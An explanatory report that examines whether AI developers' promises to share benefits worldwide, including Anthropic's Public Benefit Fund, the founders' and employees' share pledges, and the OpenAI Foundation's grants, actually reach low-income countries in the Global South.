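# Do AI developers' promises to share benefits worldwide reach the Global South?

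## What have AI developers promised the world, and when has a promise arrived?

Several frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, say that their work will benefit all of humanity. OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, and Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, both describe this as their mission. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has written something close to it into its legal purpose. These statements are in effect a promise from firms in the United States and Britain to people who mostly live in other countries. Researchers and officials call the attempt to keep such a promise "benefit sharing".

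### The mission statements

OpenAI's 2018 Charter concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the company defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Under the Charter's first principle, "Broadly distributed benefits", OpenAI commits to using any influence it gains over AGI "for the benefit of all" and to avoiding uses that "unduly concentrate power". The principle also states, "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity." A fiduciary duty is ordinarily a legal duty to put someone else's interests first, such as a trustee's duty to a beneficiary named in the trust, and humanity is a much vaguer beneficiary. The Charter specifies no amount, date or list of recipients, and it doesn't appoint anyone outside the company to check compliance.

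Google DeepMind writes that it is "working to ensure AI benefits everyone". Its web page *Finding humour in AI* gives the mission as "to build AI responsibly to benefit humanity" and links this to the company's internal culture. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a US for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' interests. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) quotes Anthropic's purpose, to develop advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity", and notes that the company's legal form does not oblige it to redistribute profits above any threshold.

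A company could honour all of these sentences by selling a chatbot in every country or by paying every person a dividend. The wording does not settle whether "everyone" means each person or people on average, or whether a call-centre worker who loses a job and gains a free tutor has benefited. OpenAI acknowledged this in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, where it hoped for a "global conversation" about how to distribute the benefits and share access fairly. Its newer statement, *Built for broad benefit*, refers to distributing benefits "as widely as possible", which leaves open who judges what is possible.

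The OpenAI Nonprofit Commission (2025), which advised OpenAI on its charitable arm, warned that "all" too often means "some". The commission itself drew on institutions representing over 7 million Americans, fewer than one in a thousand people worldwide.

### What benefit sharing means

Dennis and colleagues, writing for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research institute, define benefit sharing as deliberate efforts to widen or speed up other countries' access to the economic and social gains from AI. This excludes AI's spread through ordinary markets, which may make benefit sharing redundant if it happens fast enough. The definition does allow mixed motives. Between January 2020 and September 2023, the Export-Import Bank of the United States authorised nearly $8 million to help other countries buy American AI technology. Dennis and colleagues consider more lending of this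 kind a promising form of benefit sharing, though it is plainly export promotion as well.

They sort the options by what changes hands, which may be development resources, access to finished systems, or money.

Development resources are the inputs for making AI: computing power ("compute"), data, skilled people and knowledge of how to train a model. As part of a $1 billion digital programme in Kenya, for example, Microsoft and G42, an AI company from Abu Dhabi, announced an innovation lab in Nairobi to support local entrepreneurs and organisations that develop AI services. Any one input is of little use without the others, so a university gains little from a cluster of chips if it has nobody to run it. Training people also carries the risk that they will leave. In 2022, only a fifth of the AI researchers who had trained in India reportedly stayed there.

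Sharing access means letting people use finished systems through an app, through a paid connection that programmers can build products on, or by downloading a published model. In January 2025 a ChatGPT Plus subscription cost $20 a month worldwide, which over a year came to at least a fifth of average annual income in low-income countries. Developers could widen access by charging less in poorer countries, as Netflix and Microsoft already do for other services, but customers in rich countries can disguise their location and pay the lower price. Lower prices also wouldn't help people who are offline, and in 2023 only 37% of people in Sub-Saharan Africa used the internet.

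Money can take the form of cash, shares or grants. One proposal is the Windfall Clause, a binding promise by an AI firm to give away a set share of its profits above a very high threshold. The firm would sign before it had any such profits, while the promise still looked cheap. Recipients may well prefer money to chips or subscriptions of equal value, because they can spend it on things unrelated to AI. But a cash transfer does not by itself give a country a role in building the technology or a say over it.

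Dennis and colleagues find three motives behind the calls for sharing: economic growth, technological self-determination and geopolitics.

Nearly 700 million people live in extreme poverty. AI could help them by raising productivity and improving health care and schooling in poor countries, but the gains may go first to rich countries and to owners of capital. Automation could also erode poorer countries' current advantage in labour-intensive work.

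Self-determination is a country's ability to develop, adopt and regulate technology according to its own needs, without undue outside control. People who care most about this worry that hospitals and ministries will come to run on systems that a foreign company or government can switch off.

A powerful state may have geopolitical reasons to share the benefits of AI, such as gaining allies, customers, or other countries' adherence to safety rules. One precedent is Atoms for Peace, the American programme that promoted peaceful uses of nuclear technology while trying to limit the dangers. Both leading AI powers have made offers. China's Global AI Governance Initiative includes "shared benefits" among its principles, and a US-led partnership pledged $100 million for training and access in developing countries.

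These motives can conflict within a single project. Suppose a government accepts cheap cloud computing on condition that it uses no other provider. The deal may raise the country's economic output and win the provider's home state an ally, but leave the country less able to build its own technology. An economist, a diplomat and a local software firm could reasonably disagree about whether the deal had worked.

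### Where AI development happens

The promise matters more because very few countries can currently build advanced AI for themselves. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey by Stanford University's HAI institute, lists 50 notable AI models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China, 5 from South Korea and 2 from all of Europe. OpenAI alone released 19 of them. The research group Epoch AI chooses the models by hand, so the numbers show a rough pattern rather than a complete count.

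Investment is even more unevenly distributed. Private investors put $344.7 billion into AI companies in 2025, according to Stanford HAI, and $285.9 billion of it, or 83%, went to the United States. Europe received $20.9 billion and China $12.4 billion. The Chinese figure is probably too low to reflect the country's total spending because it excludes government funds, which put an estimated $184 billion into Chinese AI firms between 2000 and 2023.

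Compute follows a similar pattern. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the AI compute that companies and governments have acquired since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. The American share is rising and reached 78% of new compute in the first half of 2026, according to the Taiwanese journalist 何 (2026) in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*. China has about 18% of the chips, but they are weaker on average, partly because of US export controls.

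American companies can run data centres abroad, so the share of AI compute they own can differ from the share located in the US. Five US companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. China's compute is harder to measure because of smuggling. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* excludes smuggled chips, which by Epoch's median estimate made up roughly a third of China's total compute by the end of 2025.

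Elsewhere there are often no specialised AI data centres to measure. The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded* describes a University of Oxford study in which Vili Lehdonvirta, Zoe Jay Hawkins and Boxi Wu examined the customer websites of nine large cloud providers. They found such centres in only 32 countries. American companies ran 87 of the centres, Chinese companies 39 and European companies 6.

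China is therefore the main, though partial, exception to American dominance. Its models have almost caught up in quality, with the best American model leading by just 2.7% in March 2026, according to Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026). But China is far behind in revenue. Epoch AI estimates that its six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

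Europe builds few leading models but plays a larger part in research on how to share AI's benefits. Of the eight people who wrote the benefit-sharing report, including Dennis and Manning, five worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI or at Oxford. The other three worked at institutions in Canada and the United States and at the United Nations. These affiliations show where the research jobs are, but not where the researchers come from or whose interests they have at heart.

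### Who the Global South is

Writers on this subject often call the intended beneficiaries the Global South, meaning the low- and middle-income countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and Oceania. Some prefer "Global Majority". Dennis and colleagues use the World Bank's income threshold, which includes countries with a national income of $14,005 per person or less in 2023. That puts China in the same group as Rwanda, which makes little sense for questions about who controls AI.

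Even without China, the term "Global South" covers countries with very different bargaining power. India has about 1.4 billion people, and AI companies want them as customers. Private investors put $4.1 billion into Indian AI firms in 2025, more than into German ones. That December, Microsoft pledged $17.5 billion for AI infrastructure in India, and Amazon announced over $35 billion by 2030 for AI and logistics there. Brazil, with more than 200 million people, is also a large market, but Stanford HAI does not list it among the top fifteen destinations for private AI investment. Rwanda has about 14 million people and much less to offer developers or withhold from them. A promise to "the Global South" could therefore benefit India and change little for Rwanda.

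Hosting a data centre or factory also doesn't necessarily give a country much influence over the owner. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) divides the AI supply chain into 137 elements and separates what a country's own firms do from activity on its territory. Vietnamese firms account for one position in the chain, while Vietnam's territory hosts four, including the assembly and testing of chips. Swiss firms account for nine positions, while Switzerland's territory hosts one. Liu and Turobov caution that neither kind of link is enough to establish government control.

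### From pledge to outcome

A promise to share benefits can be at any of five stages: pledge, commitment, disbursement, receipt or outcome. An early stage is easy to mistake for a late one, as a hypothetical grant shows.

Suppose the head of an AI company announces at a summit that it will give $10 million so that 200 rural clinics in Malawi can use an AI assistant for maternal health. This is a pledge, and the company can still back out, though doing so would be somewhat embarrassing. Six months later, it signs a contract with a Malawian charity for $6 million over two years and makes the remaining $4 million conditional on a review. The $6 million is now a commitment, because the charity could sue for it.

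By the end of the second year, the company has disbursed $5 million, including $2 million in credits for using its own models. The assistant is running in 120 clinics, which count as having received it. The other 80 lack reliable electricity or a connection. The outcome is whether mothers and babies at the 120 clinics are healthier than they would have been without the assistant. Measuring that requires comparing those clinics with similar ones that didn't have it.

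A press release could truthfully cite $10 million, $6 million, $5 million or 120 clinics without showing whether any patient was better off. A shortfall need not mean the company acted in bad faith, since it did not cause the power cuts. Some promises also skip stages, as when a company pays without ever making a binding commitment, or a free chatbot reaches people without a grant.

In *Built to benefit everyone*, Bret Taylor (2025), the chair of OpenAI's board, valued the OpenAI Foundation's stake in the company at about $130 billion. The stake could pay for a great deal, but nobody in Malawi or anywhere else receives any of that value until the foundation spends it.

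The five stages also do not capture who decides what to provide. In the invented case, nobody asked the clinics what they needed. The midwives might have chosen the AI assistant, or they might have asked for ambulance fuel. If the assistant saved lives, some of them might not mind that a distant company had picked it, but others might mind a good deal, especially if the company could withdraw it. Evaluating the developers' promises therefore means asking both whether anything arrives and who decided what it should be.

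## What do the current pledges commit the companies to?

Anthropic and OpenAI have each set aside shares worth tens of billions of dollars or more for the public good. Each company's commitment depends on how much it has promised, what has to happen before it pays, what legal form the promise takes and who can change it. For someone in Malawi, the first questions might be who can receive the money and whether the pledge names any country.

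### Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund

On 18 October 2026, a month before it first sold shares to the public, Anthropic announced the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. Under the terms in Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), the company would put 5% of its shares into the fund if stockholders approve. The board may add another 2% for every 50% that the company's value rises above a set baseline. The fund is a limited liability company that Anthropic wholly owns and therefore controls.

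The *Fortune* journalist Canelakes (2026) reports in *'Voluntary, revocable'* that Anthropic has already contributed 846.8 million shares, worth about $74 billion at the closing price on 23 November. This implies that the stockholders approved, though Canelakes does not mention a vote. The 5% refers to the company as of 30 June, and Anthropic has since issued new stock. The fund's shares came to about 4.7% of the company at the offer price of $83, which valued it at $1.5 trillion.

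It is harder to say what the transfer commits Anthropic to, because the company has moved its own shares into an entity it also owns. Unlike the charity in the Malawian example, nobody outside Anthropic is known to have a claim they could take to court. The company has promised to explain the fund's governance in the coming months, but it had not published full details by 21 November, according to Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic's Record IPO Could Route $156 Billion to Charity*. It also has not announced a timetable for payouts. Until Anthropic publishes the rules, outsiders can't tell whether it could take the shares back.

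According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company must also weigh the interests of people it materially affects because it is a public benefit corporation, and a separate trust elects most of the board, partly to protect that balance. But this duty does not require Anthropic to pay anyone a particular sum. The fund's shares carry no votes, so they would give even a charity with a large claim on them no say in the company.

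The announcement leaves the choice of recipients almost completely open. Anthropic might explore "large donations to traditional nonprofits or direct distributions to specific populations". The announcement's main example is helping workers harmed by AI, and it doesn't name a country. The clearest restriction is that the fund will not use its Anthropic equity for lobbying or political giving, in the United States or elsewhere.

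### How the fund could grow

The rule for adding shares can be read in two ways. Suppose the company's value triples from the baseline. If each step equals 50% of the original baseline, the company has reached four steps, and the board may add 8%, for a total of 13%. If each step is instead 50% above the previous one, the steps fall at 1.5, 2.25 and about 3.4 times the baseline. The company has then reached only two steps, and the board may add 4%, for a total of 9%.

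At three times the valuation at the initial public offering (IPO), the difference between 9% with compounded steps and 13% with simple steps would be worth about $180 billion. The gap widens as the company grows, and at ten times the baseline, simple steps would give 41% and compounded steps 15%. The phrase "a set baseline" fits simple steps slightly better, but simple steps would add up to the entire company at about 25 times the baseline, which the board probably did not intend.

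Canelakes cites a TechCrunch report that the baseline is the $83 IPO price, which would put the first step near $124.50 a share. The stock opened at $111.50 on 19 November and closed at $87.64 two trading days later. With a price this volatile, it matters whether a brief spike would count. It also matters whether the test uses the share price or the value of the whole company, because issuing new shares can raise the company's value without raising the share price. Anthropic has yet to set out the milestones in detail.

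None of this obliges the board to add to the original 5%, though it may choose to. A cautious lawyer would therefore count only the 5% as a promise.

### What the fund is worth per person

Early estimates put the 5% at about $48 billion, based on the $965 billion valuation in Bloomberg's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026). Divided among 8.2 billion people, that would be a single payment of about $6 each. If the fund instead kept its capital and paid out 4% a year, each person would get about 23 cents a year. At the 5%'s November value of $74 billion, each person would get about $9 once or 36 cents a year. If the company then tripled in value from the IPO and the board added every share it could, the single payment would be about $71 with simple steps or $49 with compounded ones.

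An equal split among everyone is about the least useful way to spend the money. Divided among only the nearly 700 million people in extreme poverty, $74 billion would come to about $106 each, at least a month's income for most of them. The fund is large enough to matter a good deal in poor countries, but its published terms don't require it to spend anything there.

The 4% payout is only an illustration, and the fund would need cash to make it. Jay Ritter, who studies public offerings at the University of Florida, told the Associated Press that the fund could sell shares, or Anthropic might eventually pay dividends (Pollard and Grantham-Philips, 2026, *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans*). Dividends seem a long way off, because Anthropic has roughly $900 billion in long-term spending commitments, nearly all for computing and infrastructure (Zinner, 2026, *Anthropic After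 the IPO*). The fund would probably have to sell shares, and each sale would reduce its stake in any later growth.

### The founders' and employees' shares

Anthropic's seven co-founders have separately pledged to give away 80% of their own equity. The pledged shares were worth $112 billion at the IPO price (Pollard, 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*). That is considerably more than the fund holds, but the promise is legally weaker. Canelakes found that Anthropic's S-1, the document a company files with US regulators before selling shares to the public, describes the pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. Companies can be liable to investors for misleading statements in an S-1, so this wording is a better guide to the legal position than any speech or blog post.

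The co-founders have not settled when they will give, exactly how much or to whom. They also cannot sell many of their shares for up to a year after the IPO. At least one has apparently chosen a first cause, a savings programme for American children called Trump Accounts. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said in November that a co-founder would soon donate to it.

Faisal counts roughly 20% of Anthropic's shares as earmarked for the public good, including the founders' pledge. At the IPO valuation, that pledge comes to about 7.5% of the company, so more than a third of the total depends on the seven founders keeping their word. They may well do so, but Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy at the Urban Institute in Washington, told Pollard that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe". He expects AI donors to act with more urgency than earlier ones,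 though, because they believe the technology is both very promising and very dangerous.

About half of Anthropic's employees have also pledged shares. The company adds three shares for each share that longer-serving employees pledge, and one for each share that newer employees pledge. TechCrunch estimated that employees had pledged about $23 billion, which would draw about $53 billion in matching shares. The matching promise looks firmer than the founders' pledge because Anthropic filed the plan with its S-1 and, according to Faisal, reserved more than 550 million shares to meet pledges made before 30 September.

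The employees choose the charities, and their donations may turn out to be the most direct way for Anthropic's wealth to reach poor countries. Faisal lists GiveWell, an American organisation that directs donations to health programmes in low-income countries, among the likely recipients. Others include AI safety groups, and Pollard also found animal welfare charities preparing for donations. Most employees can't sell or give away the bulk of their shares until spring 2027. Even then, some of the money will sit in donor-advised funds, charitable accounts with no annual payout requirement.

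Because these promises consist of shares, the eventual recipients bear the risk that the price falls. TechCrunch valued the fund, the employees' pledges and the company's match at a combined $156 billion when the stock traded near $95. Canelakes calculates that the same shares were worth $144 billion at the close on 23 November and would be worth about $136 billion at the IPO price. A clinic could not base a five-year staffing budget on these amounts until somebody sold the stock.

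### The OpenAI Foundation

OpenAI has given a larger stake to a body more separate from the company, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation held 26% of the for-profit company when OpenAI completed its restructuring in 2025. This is the roughly $130 billion stake that Taylor described. The Foundation also has a warrant, a right to receive more shares if the company reaches a certain milestone.

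Neowin's *OpenAI cements new corporate structure for long term AGI mission* gives the milestone as a more than tenfold rise in the share price after 15 years. The original stake implied a company worth about $500 billion, so with the same number of shares the company would have to be worth more than $5 trillion. The Foundation's existing 26% would then be worth $1.3 trillion, before any additional shares. OpenAI has called the additional shares "significant" but has not given a number. According to the *November update* from Not For Private Gain, a campaign group critical of OpenAI's plans, they partly replace the nonprofit's older right to all profits above a cap, which it lost in the restructuring.

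The OpenAI Foundation is a separate legal body that formally controls OpenAI, although their boards overlap heavily. Anthropic, by contrast, controls the money in its charitable fund. McKay notes in *OpenAI Completes Restructuring* that the attorneys general of California and Delaware reviewed OpenAI's restructuring. State officials also continue to oversee charities after they receive their assets. This oversight would make it difficult for OpenAI to take back the Foundation's shares, but it does not give anyone outside the United States a right to a grant.

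The Foundation's main commitment is to spend $25 billion, a little under a fifth of what its stake was worth at the time, on medical breakthroughs and "AI resilience", meaning practical ways to protect society from AI's risks. OpenAI set no deadline. The commitment comes to about $3 per person worldwide, but the Foundation plans to fund research and infrastructure, so that figure may badly understate or overstate the benefit.

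Who benefits depends largely on what the researchers discover and what it costs. A cheap malaria vaccine would help people in Africa more than people in Europe or North America. An expensive gene therapy for a disease of old age might take decades to reach a public hospital in Lilongwe. Both would be medical breakthroughs, and the commitment does not favour either.

### The Public Wealth Fund and other plans

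In April 2026, OpenAI proposed a "Public Wealth Fund". As Pollard and Grantham-Philips describe it, the fund would hold a stake in "AI-driven economic growth" across many companies and could pay the returns directly to people, whether or not they already owned investments. This is a policy recommendation, so a government would have to create the fund before anyone received a payment.

The public fund that OpenAI proposed in a paper on industrial policy probably would not include people in the Global South. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has discussed public ownership of AI shares with American lawmakers from both parties. A fund created by Congress would most likely pay Americans, much as Alaska's oil fund pays Alaska residents. Pollard and Grantham-Philips mention no plan for payments abroad. A Kenyan ChatGPT subscriber could then add to the fund's returns without being eligible for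 any of them.

Elon Musk's pledge is limited to the United States. In October 2026 he promised to donate some shares in his company SpaceX, which also develops AI, to benefit children there. Pollard and Grantham-Philips do not say how many shares, and they note that Musk has tended to avoid traditional philanthropy.

Microsoft does have plans for specific poorer countries, Kenya and India, but these are mainly investments from which it hopes to gain customers and revenue. They may help local economies more than a charitable grant would, but Microsoft is not promising to give up part of its profits. Pollard and Grantham-Philips's account of how AI companies plan to share their wealth includes no pledge of shares from Microsoft or Google.

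| Pledge | Amount | What has to happen | Legal form | Who can change it | Who may receive | Country named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | 5% of shares, about $74 billion in November 2026; 2% more at each step if the board agrees | Shares transferred; no payout date | LLC that Anthropic owns | Anthropic | Nonprofits or "specific populations" | None |
| Anthropic co-founders | 80% of their equity, about $112 billion at the IPO price | Founders decide when to give | Revocable statement of intent | Each co-founder | Undecided | None |
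| Anthropic employees, with company match | About $76 billion at $95 a share | Employees donate; most must wait until spring 2027 | Written matching plan | Employees and Anthropic, within the plan's terms | Charities that employees choose | None |
| OpenAI Foundation's stake | 26% of the company, about $130 billion in 2025, plus a warrant | Foundation sells or borrows to spend; warrant needs a tenfold price rise | Property of a nonprofit | Foundation's board, under state oversight | Anyone within its mission | None |
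| OpenAI Foundation's spending commitment | $25 billion | Foundation makes grants; no deadline | Announced commitment | Foundation's board | Health and AI resilience projects | None |
| Public Wealth Fund | Unspecified | A government creates it | Policy proposal | Lawmakers | The public, probably of one country | Probably the United States |
| Musk's SpaceX shares | Unspecified | Musk donates | Announced pledge | Musk | Children | United States |
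| Microsoft in India | $17.5 billion | Microsoft builds infrastructure | Commercial investment | Microsoft | Customers and local firms | India |

The largest pools of money thus neither exclude the Global South nor reserve anything for it.

### Foundation or LLC?

Several criticisms of Anthropic's fund concern how much control the company has kept. A US private foundation must distribute at least 5% of its endowment's value each year, while an LLC has no such minimum and has to disclose less about its activities. If the 5% rule applied to Anthropic's fund, the fund would have to pay out about $3.7 billion a year at the November share price. (The rule covers a tax category, and not every charity with "foundation" in its name belongs to it.) Bill Gates and Michael Dell put their computer fortunes into private foundations, but more recent technology billionaires, including Mark Zuckerberg, have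 preferred LLCs.

Anthropic defends the LLC as a way to get "adjustability between different forms of giving". There is a reasonable case for this, since nobody knows which workers AI will displace or what they'll need. A fund with a narrow charter could end up paying for retraining when people needed cash. Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, agreed that an LLC can make some payments to individuals that a charity could not. The tax treatment also counts somewhat in Anthropic's favour, because the company can claim a deduction only when it moves shares to a public charity, not when it sets up the fund.

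But Mittendorf also warned that spending outside traditional charity creates a "gray area", where it may be hard to tell how the public benefits. In October he described the announcement as mostly "an intention to do things in the future". The transfer of shares has since resolved part of that objection, but Anthropic has not yet announced a payment from the fund to anyone outside the company.

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a frequent critic of AI companies, was harsher, accusing Anthropic of "playing games" and trying to win public favour while "still holding control and resisting disclosure". He is right about control, since Anthropic owns the fund. It seems too early to judge his claim about disclosure, because the company has promised further details. His charge about its motives is much harder to check.

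Phil Buchanan, who leads the Center for Effective Philanthropy, an American research group, welcomed the pledge but found it too abstract to assess. He urged Anthropic to support effective existing nonprofits and to avoid the "arrogance" of earlier technology donors, who assumed that success in business made them wise about philanthropy. His advice would presumably favour organisations with experience in poor countries over a new programme designed in San Francisco.

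Anthropic could, for example, promise a minimum annual payout or reserve part of the fund for low-income countries without choosing the projects in advance. Either commitment would let it keep most of its flexibility. It has already accepted one such limit by ruling out political spending.

The need for direct payments is also a weaker argument for an LLC when the recipients are the world's poorest people. GiveDirectly, an American nonprofit, already sends unconditional cash to poor households. Pollard reports that it has spent months preparing to expand and has raised investment for a larger supply of the mobile phones that recipients need to get their transfers. US charity law allows these payments because they relieve poverty. An LLC would be more useful if Anthropic wanted to pay people who were not poor, such as American office workers who had lost well-paid jobs to AI.

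## Where has the developers' money gone so far?

OpenAI's nonprofit arm had about $14 million at the start of 2025, according to a tax filing obtained by the *New York Times* and described in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). By late 2026, as the OpenAI Foundation, it was approving more than that in grants in an average week. Of the large pools of shares in AI companies set aside for the public, only the Foundation's has funded much grantmaking so far.

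A recipient's location is a poor guide to where the money ends up. A university in Washington might spend its grant on nurses in Zambia, and a charity in Nairobi might spend most of its grant on American software. It therefore helps to ask where the recipient is based, where it spends the money, where the intended beneficiaries live and who keeps whatever the grant produces.

### From $41 million to $1 billion

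The OpenAI Foundation awarded about $41 million to over 200 organisations in 2025, according to the filing that Slashdot describes. At the end of that year it held $140.2 billion in OpenAI equity and rights to another $26.8 billion in shares. The grants came to about 0.025% of that total. This comparison is rather harsh, because the Foundation started the year with little and OpenAI completed its restructuring only in October.

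Nearly all of the OpenAI Foundation's 2025 money stayed in the United States, leaving less than $1 million for the rest of the world. Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Foundation to Donate $40.5 Million to US Nonprofits* (2025) puts the American share at $40.5 million, for 208 nonprofits whose work includes technology training for young people and mental health support for veterans.

The pace has since picked up. In March 2026, Taylor wrote in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* that the Foundation expected to invest at least $1 billion over the next year. By December it had approved $1 billion in eight months and paid out several hundred million, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026). The Foundation had thus committed the $1 billion early but had not yet paid it all out.

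A billion dollars is about 0.6% of what the OpenAI Foundation's stake was worth at the end of 2025. The 5% payout rule for private foundations does not apply to the Foundation, but if it did, the Foundation would have to pay out roughly $8 billion a year. The Foundation is still building up its staff and would struggle to spend that much well.

### Grants within the United States

The 2025 grants came from the People-First AI Fund, to which the Foundation had committed $50 million. The Foundation later awarded the remaining $9.5 million and promised another $50 million for 2026, according to the OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund*. The second round went to 163 nonprofits in 35 US states and Washington, D.C. One of them, JustFix in New York, is exploring AI tools to help renters facing eviction, and another, the Nashville Jazz Workshop, plans to make its concert archive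 searchable.

These grants are unrestricted, and the OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) emphasises that grantees can choose any AI product or none. The nonprofits presumably keep whatever they build. Taylor writes that the Foundation launched the fund on the advice of the OpenAI Nonprofit Commission, which had mainly consulted Americans. This explains the fund's American focus.

The Foundation's largest grant to a named recipient is also domestic. It has committed $100 million to the Common Health Coalition, an American health collaborative that will use AI to help doctors find and treat people with hepatitis C. According to Makanju in *AI for Civil Society and Philanthropy*, the initial goal is to double cure rates in Alabama, Illinois, Louisiana and Massachusetts. The coalition plans to add other regions and diseases later.

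### Data for medical research

Public Data for Health is a science programme with more than $125 million in initial grants for datasets that researchers can share. Its grantees include OpenADMET, which will test how well AI predicts a drug's passage through the body, and CTD Commons, which will try to acquire and publish the records of failed drug programmes. The University of North Carolina (UNC) is using a grant to create data for personalised cancer vaccines. ABC7 San Francisco's *OpenAI foundation gifts UNC Lineberger a $40M grant for research* (2026) gives the amount as $40 million.

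All three projects have American leaders, and most of the money will probably be spent in the United States, but the results are meant to be shared abroad. *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) promises to make the data broadly available while protecting patients' privacy. UNC's anonymised data will be open to researchers around the world, so a biologist in Accra could use it without having to request it from UNC.

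A well-equipped laboratory in Boston, or OpenAI itself, might still get much more out of the same files than the biologist in Accra. The Foundation could partly correct this by also paying for computing time and research posts in poorer countries.

### Farmers, cities and clinics abroad

The OpenAI Foundation's clearest programme for poorer countries is a $60 million effort to bring AI weather and crop disease forecasts to small farmers. It aims to reach 100 million farmers in South Asia, Southeast Asia and East Africa within three years, according to the Foundation's *AI forecasting for smallholder farmers*. That is 60 cents per farmer, which is plausible because forecasts can be sent by text message.

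Conventional weather forecasting requires expensive supercomputers, but AI models can now match its accuracy with far less computing. The University of Chicago and the University of California, Berkeley will help national weather agencies adapt these models to farmers' needs, such as predicting when the monsoon's sustained rains will start. Two nonprofits, Precision Development and Digital Green, will turn the predictions into advice. A farmer who learns that a dry spell will follow the first rains can wait to sow and avoid losing the crop.

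At least three of the six recipients get their money through American universities, including AIM for Scale, a group that receives its share through Notre Dame in Indiana. A fourth, the International Maize and Wheat Improvement Center, has its headquarters in Mexico. The Foundation discloses only the total for all six.

The Foundation wants national weather and agricultural institutions to run the services eventually, with governments and development banks paying for them. This would leave the countries with a public service they can operate themselves, but the forecasts may stop when the grant ends if the banks decline to pay. The programme was only announced in September 2026, so it is too early to know whether the plan will work.

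Some of the money could also return to OpenAI. The new forecasts will appear in FarmerChat, Digital Green's advice app. Digital Green's *Cultivating the Future* explains that the app has used a customised version of an OpenAI model. The arrangement may still be a good deal for farmers, because Digital Green chose a small model to keep costs down, but it is less independent than the People-First grants.

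Cities Deliver, a $50 million programme with the Rockefeller Foundation, is open to the whole world. It offers $500,000 to $2 million each to nonprofits that help city governments use AI in public services. If all the money goes into grants, it will fund 25 to 100 projects. Applications closed on 29 November 2026, so how much will go to poorer countries is not yet known.

The programme's history is encouraging, though. The Rockefeller Foundation previously supported projects in Cali, Cape Town and Rio de Janeiro, and it plans further grants to extend several of them. Rio's flood alerts would reach more residents, and a system for forecasting dengue outbreaks would expand from Cali to Cartagena. Both projects address problems local people already had, and local institutions helped develop the solutions.

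OpenAI the company, not its Foundation, is a partner in Horizon 1000, a programme for African clinics that begins in Rwanda. OpenAI and the Gates Foundation have together committed $50 million and hope to reach 1,000 clinics and the communities around them by 2028. This comes to $50,000 per clinic, but OpenAI's *Horizon 1000* (2026) counts technology and technical support towards the $50 million, as well as funding. The cash portion matters because a clinic can't pay a nurse with model credits, and because access to a model may cost OpenAI much less to provide than a customer would pay for it.

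Other developers have put money into African and Indian languages. Pollard (2026) reports in *Gates Foundation launches coalition to build more representative language data sets* that Google has funded Project Vaani, which aims to record more than 150,000 hours of speech across every district in India. Google's charitable arm and Microsoft also support an open call for African language projects, according to Microsoft's *LINGUA Africa Open Call*.

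In September 2026, several developers joined a broader coalition that aims to help 3.4 billion people use AI in their own languages within five years. Roughly half of the 60 signatories come from Africa or South Asia, a much higher proportion than in most AI initiatives. They plan to build shared data under open licences. Local firms could use this data, but it would also help American developers win new customers. The Gates Foundation's *Global organizations announce five-year goal to help more than 3 billion people* (2026) gives no funding figures for the commitment and leaves the coalition's governance to be settled over the coming year.

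The Gates Foundation also sets a useful standard for traceability. Its public grant record, *Masakhane Research Foundation* (2025), shows that it committed $4,998,785 over 40 months to an organisation in Kilifi, Kenya, for language tools serving Africa. If the OpenAI Foundation published a similar record for every grant, it would remove most of the guesswork from estimates of where its money goes.

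### PRISMA: who gets what from a study of mothers and babies?

In December 2026, the OpenAI Foundation gave $74.8 million to a study of maternal and child health called PRISMA, the Pregnancy Risk, Infant Surveillance, Measurement Alliance. GW Today's *OpenAI Foundation $74.8 Million Grant Supports Milken Institute SPH Research Consortium* (2026) calls the gift the largest private grant in the history of George Washington University (GW), which co-leads the consortium. The study covers the United States and six much poorer countries: Ghana, Kenya, India, Nigeria, Pakistan and Zambia.

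PRISMA began in 2022 with money from the Gates Foundation and has enrolled 20,000 pairs of mothers and children. Researchers in each country follow women through pregnancy and their children through early life. They perform ultrasound exams, test for infections, and measure nutrients and exposure to pollutants. Because every site uses the same protocol, scientists can compare a pregnancy in Zambia with one in Pakistan. Such data is scarce, partly because medical researchers have often excluded pregnant women from studies.

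The new grant will pay for a research centre in the United States, a repository for biological specimens, and datasets that combine several kinds of measurements for use with AI. The grant equals about $3,740 for each pair enrolled so far, though the families will not receive it as cash.

The participating countries do benefit from the study. It employs local researchers, and GW leads efforts to build skills across the consortium. Some women may receive scans and tests that their usual clinic could not offer. The largest benefit could come later, if the researchers find a cheap way to prevent stillbirths or premature births. Nigeria and Pakistan would have more to gain from this than the United States, because many more babies die there.

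In return, the sites supply data about thousands of women and children, and perhaps blood and tissue. The United States gets the new centre, research jobs, publications and the ability to attract further grants. GW has not published how much of the $74.8 million each country will receive.

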